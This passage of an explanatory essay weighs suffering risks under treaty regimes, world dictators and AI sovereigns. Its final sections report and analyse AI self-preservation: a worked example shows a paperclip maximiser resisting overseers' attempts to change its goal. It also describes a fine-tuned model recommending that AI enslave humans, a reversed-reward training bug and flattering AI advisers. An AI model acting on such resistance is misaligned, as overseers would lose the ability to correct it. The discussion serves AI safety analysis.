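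The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory beyond Earth, but a member can leave on a year's notice. It has no rules about how settlers must treat the minds they create. Existing treaties therefore provide less control over weapons than a singleton would have, and they barely address the practices that could lead to an s-risk.

### Cruelty behind a secure border

Assadi thinks strong defence could allow a group to escape unwanted competition. For thousands of years, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farming peoples who might have displaced them. Similarly, a future community might settle a distant star system and live by its own values without having to outcompete anyone.

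Baumann's worry about strong defence applies to the same situation. Strong defence protects against invasion, but it can leave people unprotected from their own ruler, because nobody outside can stop or deter him. Baumann thinks this may be an even bigger concern than strong offence. He considers strong defence fairly likely in a civilisation spread over many galaxies, where distance alone might make attack impractical.

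A treaty that reliably protected borders would have a similar effect on Earth. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and soon drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people in less than four years. The UN General Assembly condemned the intervention and let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. A treaty regime able to stop every invasion would have stopped this one. Many other invasions have caused mass suffering without rescuing anybody, so a ban on invasions would probably have helped humans overall during the last century. It might not help digital minds, because a single secure territory could hold more of them than the number of people who have ever died in war.

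Strong defence does protect kind communities from cruel conquerors and makes some threats useless. If attack were easy, a sadistic power might conquer everyone else and spread its practices. Baumann's argument is therefore strongest where outsiders would be willing to intervene and treat the victims better.

Suppose that a treaty regime divides space into 100 equal territories, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of becoming permanently cruel. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. If a single government with the same 2 per cent chance ruled all of space, there would be a 2 per cent chance that all of it became cruel and a 98 per cent chance that none of it did. The expected amount of cruelty is the same in both cases. But even one territory could contain far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. The treaty regime would therefore make some s-risk very likely,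 while the single government would make the worst possible one more likely.

The numbers would not stay equal if the territories also competed. Under a regime that banned only weapons, territories could undercut one another with cheap digital labour, and those that protected digital workers would lose business. This could push each territory's chance of cruelty well above 2 per cent. A world government could end that competition, and so could a treaty that set minimum standards of treatment and banned trade with territories that ignored them. The trade ban would not work against a territory that produced everything it needed.

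Treaties have sometimes restricted profitable cruelty. In the nineteenth century Britain persuaded several countries to sign treaties letting its navy search their ships for slaves, and international courts set up under these treaties freed nearly 80,000 people. Brazil agreed in 1826 to ban the trade, but it kept importing slaves in large numbers until British warships began seizing ships in Brazilian ports in 1850. The treaties covered the trade at sea but not the plantations, and slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888.

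To enforce a ban on tormenting digital minds, the treaty body would need to enter any data centre, the equivalent of the plantations, free or shut down the minds it found there, and overcome any state that resisted. On Assadi's test, a body that could do all this by force would already be a world government, though one with far fewer powers than Cabrera's. States might accept it if they could keep control of everything else, but they would have to trust that its inspectors and troops would never be used to expand its powers.

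## What would one person's rule over the world risk?

A world dictatorship would leave only one ruler free to be cruel, whereas a treaty regime can leave many, each in his own territory. The dictator's character would therefore matter more than anyone's ever has. An indifferent dictator might cause suffering for profit, a sadistic one for pleasure, and a fanatical one because he thought his victims deserved it. Past dictators needed other people's help to do any of this, but a world dictator with loyal machines might not need it.

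### The people a dictator needs

Every dictator has needed people to guard him, collect his taxes and carry out his orders, and these people can desert him for a rival. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues built a theory on this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader the selectorate, and the supporters the leader needs to stay in power the winning coalition. A democratic leader needs millions of supporters, so the cheapest way to please them is with things everybody enjoys, such as safe roads. A dictator may need only a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party bosses, and he can buy their loyalty with money and houses.

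A simplified version of the model shows how much he has to pay. Let W be the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A rival can offer each supporter an equal share of the whole budget for one year. After that the rival may pick a new coalition, and a supporter who deserted has only a W/S chance of being in it. If each year counts for δ times as much as the year before, the dictator keeps his supporters by spending this share of his budget on them:

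(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

With δ at 0.9, the share is about 18 per cent if the coalition is half the selectorate and just over 10 per cent if it is a hundredth. However few supporters he needs, the share never falls below 10 per cent, because a rival can tempt them by offering them everything for a year. If he replaced them with machines that nobody could bribe, the share would fall to zero.

Supporters also limit what a dictator can do. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army went in under other officers, and troops killed at least hundreds of people. Disobedience worked better in Denmark in 1943. Georg Duckwitz, a German official in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the occupiers were about to arrest the country's Jews, and more than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden. They needed both an official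 willing to disobey and a neutral country to flee to, and they would have neither under a world dictator whose officials were machines.

80,000 Hours makes the same point about autonomous weapons, since military leaders have occasionally resisted orders they thought tyrannical. AI labour would also free the dictator from depending on taxpayers. If machines did all the productive work, he would lose no income if his subjects were sick or uneducated. Oil offers a partial precedent because it gives rulers an income that doesn't depend on their people. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods for *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and did not find that oil made governments less democratic. Oil-rich rulers still need soldiers,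 so they are less independent than a ruler with machines would be.

Until the machines could maintain and redesign themselves, the ruler would depend on engineers to do this. There might be only a few dozen engineers, but any one of them could secretly program the machines to serve someone else.

A ruler who did not depend on his subjects would also have one less motive for cruelty. Dictators have often used terror to extract work or frighten opponents, but a ruler who needed no workers and feared no opponents could do without it. How he treated his subjects would then depend on his own preferences.

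### How dictators lose power

Barbara Geddes compared types of dictatorship in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999). Military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships fifteen, and single-party regimes twenty-three, excluding those that foreign powers propped up. Officers would often rather return to barracks than split the army. A personal ruler's cronies have more reason to hold on, since they usually lose everything when he falls. A party can share rewards among its factions and outlive its leader. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later assembled a larger dataset of 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010 for *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). About half of the regime changes they studied replaced one autocracy with another.

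In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths and elections. Insiders overthrew 205 in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

Ruling the whole world would by itself protect a dictator only from foreign intervention, which accounts for about 5 per cent of these cases. His own generals could still overthrow him, and they would have more to gain by doing so. Loyal machines would therefore do more than world conquest to keep him in power. But among the very worst regimes, foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. For victims of regimes like those, having no outside power to intervene would matter far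 more than Svolik's 5 per cent suggests.

Old age would still limit one person's rule, though rulers have long tried to escape it. According to 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. A ruler's death seldom brings down his regime. *When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But a death can let a milder successor take power, and a dictator who never aged would remove that possibility.

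### An indifferent ruler

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and never went there. He wanted money from rubber, which his agents obtained by taking hostages and by mutilating or killing people in villages that delivered too little. The population fell by millions. All this could happen without Leopold enjoying any of it. Missionaries, journalists and a British consul publicised the atrocities, and foreign pressure helped force him to hand the colony over to the Belgian state. If he had ruled the world, campaigners would have had no foreign government to appeal to.

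A world dictator of the same kind might run his economy on digital workers and never ask whether they suffered. He might also fail to protect anyone from other people's cruelty. If torturing digital minds did not threaten his rule, he might see no reason to outlaw it.

Selfish desires at least have limits. The 2026 essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most people would be happy with a galaxy or two, and some with a single solar system. A ruler that rich could switch to humane methods and hardly notice the cost. In a world of several powers, people who cared about suffering might pay him to switch, but under a singleton they would own only what he let them own, so they could do little except ask. A single solar system could hold far more suffering minds than the Earth ever has, so even an indifferent ruler with modest desires might cause an s-risk.

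### A sadistic ruler

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence with four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for gain, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Psychopathy combines callousness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together, and everybody has them to some degree.

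The essay cites dictators as evidence of all this. Stalin issued detailed instructions for torture and had victims' families watch. Hitler had the execution of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. People with such traits may also be overrepresented among leaders, because they want power more and have fewer scruples about how they get it.

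Althaus and Baumann admit that these cases show only a correlation. Political instability or extreme ideology might explain the atrocities better, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), a study they cite by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, offers better evidence that an autocrat's character matters. It examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing was largely random. Economic growth changed markedly after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. Growth is very different from torture, but an autocrat who can alter a whole economy can presumably also alter how prisoners are treated.

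Screening candidates for high office would be hard. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, but the most dangerous ones have enough self-control to stay out of it. Psychopaths can also lie on questionnaires. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that nobody can cheat. Such tests would help in choosing the head of a world government, but they would not screen out someone who seized power.

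A sadist with supreme power would want each victim to suffer intensely, but it is less clear how many victims he would want. If he enjoyed watching, he could watch only a limited amount of suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes most malevolent people's desires as self-centred and opportunistic, and adds that many of them wish they were different. World rule would also remove one motive for harm, because a ruler without rivals has nobody worth extorting. But a sadist could also take satisfaction in knowing about suffering he didn't watch, and no one could stop him from ordering machines to torment billions of digital minds.

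### A fanatical ruler

The same essay identifies a fanatic by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The combination makes him dangerous, because a person who hates his enemies might still change his mind if he doubts his own doctrine, and a person who is certain but peaceful would not attack anyone.

By the essay's count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Holocaust. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo, where greed was the main motive, and the First World War. The ten atrocities together caused 68 per cent of the 266 million deaths in the 116 atrocities that killed more than 100,000 people each.

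The list covers only intentional mass killing, so it omits unintended famines and epidemics, including the famine that Mao's Great Leap Forward caused in China and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. The Second World War takes up three of the ten places. The totals for three nineteenth-century cases include deaths from hunger and disease because the records are too poor to separate them. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the count from eight to seven.

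Most of these choices make little difference, but restricting the list to intentional killing matters a lot. People who set out to kill millions usually have a doctrine that justifies it, which people who let millions die through neglect don't need. The list is therefore good evidence about what drives deliberate slaughter, but not about what causes most suffering.

The essay defends the restriction by arguing that better technology makes side effects easier to avoid, so what powerful people want should increasingly decide what happens. Deaths from hunger and infection have already fallen a long way since 1800. The argument contradicts Daniel's view that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what should worry us. Factory farming supports Daniel's view, because technology multiplied suffering that hardly anyone wanted. The essay's argument is more convincing for a distant future in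 which humane methods cost almost nothing, and most convincing for a world where one person's wishes meet no resistance.

Many fanatical goals don't require anybody to suffer for long. A ruler who wanted everyone to share his religion might kill all unbelievers, which would be horrific, but death would end their suffering. A ruler who believes that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, a view called retributivism, has a reason to keep them alive. Most people hold a mild form of this view, and want limited punishment for a small number of serious criminals. A fanatic may abandon both limits, counting everyone who disagrees with him as evil and thinking no punishment too severe. He would consider the punishment his duty, whereas a sadist might be ashamed of it, and his officials could share his sense of duty more easily than a sadist's pleasure.

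The essay's researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to see how common such attitudes are, and kept the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. They asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted respondents who agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the worst people, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved it. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

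These figures probably overstate what people would do. Respondents recruited online often click quickly through strange hypothetical questions, and some may have meant only that they disapprove of evil. Many also contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51 per cent of those who passed the checks endorsed creating hell, but only about 11 per cent gave consistent answers throughout, and only 13 per cent of the original sample had passed the checks. Even if the true share were a tenth of what the survey found, tens of millions of people would hold the view, and the danger requires only one of them to rule the world. The attitude was somewhat more common among people who scored high on sadism or fanaticism.

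The essay presents religious versions of this idea as the most worrying, although it notes that no serious theologian is known to have proposed building a hell, and that both Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. A ruler could misread his own tradition, or use it as cover for cruelty he already wanted to commit. Torture systems have also existed under secular ideologies. In either case the psychological barrier might be low, because a ruler with capable machines would only have to state his wishes once, as survey respondents do, whereas torturers today have to face their victims.

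### A benign ruler and his flatterers

Some autocrats have ruled comparatively well. Althaus and Baumann mention Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Mikhail Gorbachev and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka, who had conquered Kalinga and publicly regretted the slaughter, issued edicts restricting the killing of animals. A benign world dictator could likewise end factory farming or protect digital minds quickly, without waiting for voters to demand it, while a democracy might argue about the cost for decades.

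Kindness doesn't guarantee good judgement. Marcus Aurelius wrote about duty to others but ruled an empire full of slaves. He then left it to his son Commodus, one of Rome's most notorious emperors. Ashoka's dynasty fell about fifty years after his death. A benign dictator would have to find a good successor or live forever, and if he lived forever, any moral blind spots he had might last forever too.

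A sole ruler would also have trouble finding out what was going on. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous, fictitious harvests, and the state took grain from starving villages based on these reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao in 1959, Mao dismissed him. Suppose ten advisers know a policy is causing terrible suffering, and each decides independently whether to speak up. If each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the ruler has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each adviser's chance to 1 per cent, the ruler's chance falls to about 10 per cent.

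A gentle ruler who never punished anyone could still end up surrounded by flatterers. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that when a boss judges reports partly by comparing them with his own opinion, his subordinates do best by guessing that opinion and repeating it. This can happen even when the boss sincerely wants the truth, because he has no independent way to check who is right.

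AI advisers would have no careers to protect, but they too could flatter the ruler. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research suggesting that raters favor answers that agree with them. A wise ruler could have advisers trained to contradict him, but he would have to tolerate serious criticism from them even though he could have them retrained at any moment.

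### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government. As quoted by 80,000 Hours, he lowers that to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He therefore thinks such a tyranny is 250 times likelier under a single world state than if the number of countries does not fall, but that even a single world state would probably avoid it.

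80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try to use it that way, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, close to Caplan's figure. An earlier version of the article used 10 per cent, 3 per cent and 1 per cent for a slightly different set of steps and arrived at about 1 in 30,000. The two estimates differ about a hundredfold, so neither is very reliable.

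Even the higher figure may be too low. 80,000 Hours considers the last step unlikely partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. But autocracies sometimes help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also lists several reasons democracies might have for staying out, including cost, fear of nuclear war and respect for sovereignty. The tyrant might also start by taking over a democracy or running an AI company, rather than as the head of a totalitarian state.

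Multiplying the chances of the steps is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is so powerful that the three chances are 45, 45 and 9 per cent. In the other, they are 5, 5 and 1 per cent. The averages are 25, 25 and 5 per cent, as in the article, but the true risk is about 0.9 per cent, about three times the product of the averages.

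None of these estimates measures the risk of astronomical suffering, since a tyranny over humans on Earth would fall short of that scale. But a fanatic could cause suffering on that scale without ruling everyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers it plausible that fanatics will permanently control a small part of space, and even 1 per cent of the reachable universe could be enough.

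### One ruler or a few

A dictator with loyal machines would answer to nobody, while members of a small ruling group would answer to one another, and this has sometimes mattered. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his colleagues dropped an invented case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors and ordered the release of more than a million prisoners, though few were political prisoners. In 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power without killing him. But people outside the group may gain nothing from shared rule. After a junta ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983, official investigators documented nearly 9,000 people whom its forces had made disappear.

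Suppose that any would-be ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being a sadist. The risk of sadistic rule is then 10 per cent under a dictator, but 0.9 per cent under a group of five that decides by majority, if its members are chosen independently. Group rule also makes reform less likely. If only one would-be ruler in ten cares about digital minds, the chance that those in power would protect them is 10 per cent under a dictator and 0.9 per cent under the group. Group rule therefore reduces the chance of both very cruel and very kind rule, and makes ordinary neglect more likely.

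A ruling group offers much less protection against fanaticism, because its members usually come from the same movement and share its beliefs. They may push one another to extremes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", as in the French Terror and the Cultural Revolution, in which people prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures and anyone who urges restraint looks like a traitor. A member of such a group who doubted the cause would be wise to keep quiet, whereas a lone dictator who lost faith in it could stop pursuing it.

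Group rule would probably also last longer, judging by party regimes, which is an advantage only if the group is decent and otherwise a serious drawback. A lone ruler can correct an error faster than anyone, but nobody can make him. Since a sadist or a punitive fanatic could do far more harm than an ordinary ruler's neglect, a small group still looks safer than one person, provided its members did not all come from one fanatical movement. The group would be safer only as long as the machines obeyed it as a whole. If one member could command them alone in an emergency, he could end the power-sharing by declaring one.

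## What would an AI sovereign do to beings that can suffer?

How an AI sovereign treated beings that can suffer would depend on the goal it had when it took power, because it would probably keep that goal and nobody could make it change. The goal might have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, it might be almost what its makers intended, or it might be to do whatever people would want after careful thought. Any of these goals could lead to vast suffering, even if the AI hated no one.

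### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems by how much they do on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online summary of one of its chapters, an oracle only answers questions, while a genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may reach far into the future. It would form a singleton only if it also held supreme power.

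Oracles and genies leave the decisions to somebody else. An oracle that works perfectly can still be misused, for example by a general who asks it how to overthrow the government. The result would be a dictatorship if an obedient machine made the general supreme, or a democracy if it took orders from a parliament. In both cases the risk of suffering would depend mainly on the people giving the orders.

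If someone told a genie to run the world well forever and never gave it another command, it would be a sovereign in practice, unless that person could still call it off.

### A goal unrelated to anyone's welfare

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, considers the example almost certainly too simple but still helpful. Such a machine would have reason to seize the Earth and then settle space, because more matter and energy would let it make more paperclips. It might kill all life on Earth, which would end the suffering of humans and of farmed and wild animals. But it would also need workers and researchers, and some of the minds it built for these jobs might be able to suffer.

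*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger system, such as worker robots, that suffer while doing their jobs. Pain evolved because it guides animals' behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. If it were also the most efficient way to control robots, a machine indifferent to suffering would use it. Humans evolved empathy partly because they raise children and depend on one another, but a machine that ruled alone would have no such history.

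These workers might also have few pleasures to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A central planner would want its robots to back away from a fire but might not need them to form friendships. It might therefore build workers that felt fear but no joy, if the theory is right and also applies to machines, which is far from certain.

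Research could cause suffering too. The machine might simulate human beings to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life to estimate where it might meet aliens. If the simulations were detailed enough for the animals in them to be conscious, those animals would suffer when they starved or were eaten, as real ones do. Bostrom calls such mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Tomasik thinks the machine might need very detailed simulations, because brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study with simple models. But he doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate the planet's exact physics. The machine would have to leave out most of the detail, and nobody knows whether the simulated beings could then feel pain.

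An AI might cause suffering on purpose during a conflict. Even a machine that cared only about paperclips might torment minds, or threaten to, in order to make a rival that cared about them give way. A singleton has no rivals, but it might have had to defeat some before it became a singleton, and it might meet an alien power later. Either conflict could be terrible unless the two sides reached a bargain.

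There are also reasons to expect less suffering. Tomasik points out that once the paperclip factories were running, most of the work would be repetitive, and simple machines could do it without facing hunger, predators or many accidents. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who observes that people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on unconscious processing. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might hardly need consciousness. Paperclips also need no computation once they are made, unlike simulated happy lives, which need it continually.

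Tomasik still expects the machine to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and strategy, which could be enough for an s-risk. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom estimated that a planet-mass computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its power. Running such simulations at full power for a day could repeat all human suffering to date more than 80 billion times.

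### A goal that is almost right

The near-miss argument starts from the premise that most possible goals have nothing to do with minds. If developers tried to teach an AI about happiness and pain and failed completely, it would create suffering only where that served its goals. If they almost succeeded, its plans would center on minds, and a mistake about what is good for minds could affect every one it created.

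Tomasik gives two examples in an essay for his website, Reducing Suffering. In the first, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. In the second, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI seeks whatever humans would hate most. He calls the second a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

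He also mentions a real mistake of this kind. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign described a fraudulent email as "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The reply led to hackers getting into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

A sign error has already happened in AI training. In a 2019 case cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a bug at OpenAI led a language model to learn to produce the text that people rated worst. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the text natural, and that the combined reversals left the model fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after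 it had finished. They could fix the bug and start again, but nobody could do that with a sovereign.

Tomasik uses a calculation to show why reversal matters so much. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that successfully minimised suffering could remove only that millionth, but one whose goal was reversed would create as much suffering as possible. On these figures, giving an AI the goal of minimising suffering helps only if the chance of reversal is below about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. The acceptable chance of reversal would be much higher if an AI without that goal were likely to cause much more than a millionth of the possible suffering. He suspects that people's concern for suffering does good overall, but is less sure that anyone should write it into an AI's goal.

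Near misses might still be better than indifference on average. Tomasik says an AI with slightly wrong ideas about happiness might know enough to avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to. Or the AI with wrong ideas might misunderstand sentience so badly that it created few sentient minds. Lukas Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, thinks the vast majority of flawed outcomes would probably contain no more suffering than a typical future under an AI with unrelated goals.

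The argument therefore depends on how common the worst near misses are, which nobody knows. Suppose an indifferent sovereign causes 5 units of suffering, an ordinary near miss causes 1, and a reversed goal causes 10,000. If one near miss in a thousand is a reversal, near misses cause about 11 units on average, more than twice as much as indifference. If only one in ten thousand is, they cause about 2, which is less than indifference.

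How hard an AI pursues its goal also matters. An AI office assistant with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness would mostly behave like a good one. A sovereign rebuilding galaxies would search for the arrangement that scored highest by its own standard, and that search could lead it to the cases where the standard was wrong.

Engineers can take simple precautions against a reversed goal, such as using memory that corrects its own errors and having separate teams write the goal independently and compare their versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has suggested never giving an AI a full description of human values, so that a reversed goal would not specify which outcomes humans consider worse than death. But such an AI would also have less information about what to avoid, so it might cause the same incidental suffering as an indifferent one.

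Sotala and Gloor suggest a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main one fails a safety test. They warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback, because rival AIs could then create suffering to force concessions.

Tomasik thinks research on giving AI human values could raise the risk of near misses at first and lower it later. The risk would be almost zero with no such research, because nobody would be aiming at human values, and zero with perfect research. Nobody knows whether the risk has already peaked.

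Evidence published in 2026 suggests that developers still have imprecise control over what they instil in AI. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* that January, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about a fifth of the time, and some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The experiment shows that a narrow change can shift a system's behaviour broadly and towards cruelty, but not how often careful developers would fail, because it used a 2024 model and training data chosen to be bad. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper released in July 2026, argues that success would bring a different danger, because aligning AI with society's present flawed values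 could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed, rather than on people's present values or a written list. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that followed his extrapolated wish would give him box B. Similarly, a meat-eater who fully understood what pigs feel might want factory farms closed, even if she would vote against it today.

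Yudkowsky would count the wishes of all living humans, partly so that nobody has a reason to fight over whose values go into the AI. Animals and future digital minds would have no say and would depend on humans coming to care about them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and using their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to include anyone else. As in a world democracy, the people already included would decide about those left out, though with much better information than voters have.

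Including everyone from the start would be difficult. It is unclear what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster, or whether that would still be a hen's wish. Counting digital minds would also bring back the problem of copied voters.

The proposal has two safeguards against cruel wishes. Reflection might remove the wish, as when a man who wants sinners tortured learns more about why people do wrong. The machine would also need much stronger agreement to act than to refrain. Suppose a fifth of humanity still wanted to create hell after long reflection, roughly the share that consistently endorsed the idea in some countries in the survey on fanaticism. Everyone else's objections should be enough to prevent it. But if nearly everyone came to want it, the machine would build it. Yudkowsky considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and veto it, but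 not change it.

The need for agreement could also perpetuate neglect. Suppose that after reflection 70 per cent of people want to protect simple digital minds and 30 per cent would rather have the cheap labour. That majority may be too small if protecting these minds counts as an action that needs agreement, but it should be more than enough to stop their use as workers if that use counts as the action. The outcome could therefore depend more on what the designers count as doing nothing than on what people want.

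People might agree on little except wanting to be left alone. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some owners inflicted large-scale cruelty. If only one person in ten million did so, a population of eight billion would include 800 such owners.

The prediction could also go wrong. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered more important to prevent than pain. Sotala and Gloor worry that a flawed process might give too much weight to values like these, or even pick up people's tendency to celebrate cruelty, and so result in a near miss.

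### Which of these would cause the most suffering?

Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) distinguishes between controlled AI that goes bad, near misses, and uncontrolled AI. In his later essay, he expects futures under an uncontrolled AI to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering, because they would contain astronomical amounts of goal-directed activity. An AI with compassionate goals could prevent most of that suffering. It might still run simulations and use robots that could suffer, but it would run fewer or coarser simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots to spare them pain.

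An AI with ordinary human values might be less careful. People like creating minds, and Gloor mentions nature simulations made for their beauty and elaborate games full of sentient characters. Even an AI that maximised total happiness could cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally would count each day spent designing painless robots as a loss of almost 10¹⁹ lives, so it might send robots that suffered if they were ready sooner.

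Gloor concludes that work on aligning AI with human values probably reduces suffering, but that its effects could vary widely. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. He thinks the worst near misses may contain more suffering than the average s-risk.

Tomasik compares the suffering that a rogue AI and a "human-inspired" AI might cause, using numbers he describes as made up. He assigns the rogue AI 20 units of suffering for worker robots and other subroutines, 80 for experiments and simulations, 10 for strange behaviour and 100 for the possibility that it finds a way to create more universe, for a total of 210. He gives the human-inspired AI 30 for subroutines and 60 for experiments, because people have some empathy. He then adds 100 for simulations that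 people value in themselves, such as violent games, 15 for sadists, about 3 for nature simulations and wild animals, and 70 for creating more universe. Finally, he subtracts 50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has thought of yet, which leaves about 228.

Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars", so the difference between 210 and 228 is not meaningful. Leaving out the entries for creating more universe and for undiscovered remedies lowers the rogue AI's total to 110 and the human-inspired AI's to about 208, which makes the human-inspired AI look almost twice as bad. Halving the entry for simulations that people value, with all other entries kept, lowers the human-inspired AI's total to about 178 and makes it look better than the rogue. Tomasik discusses near misses separately from his main list. He thinks their risk may be highest when AI goals resemble human values but humans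 can no longer correct them.

Neither writer gives good grounds for thinking an indifferent AI would be better or worse than one with ordinary human values. Their arguments support preferring a compassionate AI to both, and fearing most an AI that was nearly compassionate and could no longer be corrected.

### Could anyone correct it?

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI would usually protect its goal because it judges every plan, including any plan to change that goal, by the goal it has now. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and one if its overseers replace that goal. If it has a 1 per cent chance of resisting them successfully, and failing would leave it no worse off than giving in, it expects about 11 paperclips from resisting and one from giving in. An intelligent AI could understand what its makers had meant and still have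 no reason to act on it.

*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers it plausible that smarter-than-human AI would be better than humans at preserving its goals, though Gloor allows that goals may become harder to preserve as AI systems become more capable. Not every design would preserve its goals reliably. Tomasik thinks an AI built to guard its goal strictly would treat doubts about its purpose as we treat the digits of pi, observing them without letting them guide its actions. An AI with a messier, more human-like mind might change its goal after thinking about philosophy, though not necessarily for the better.

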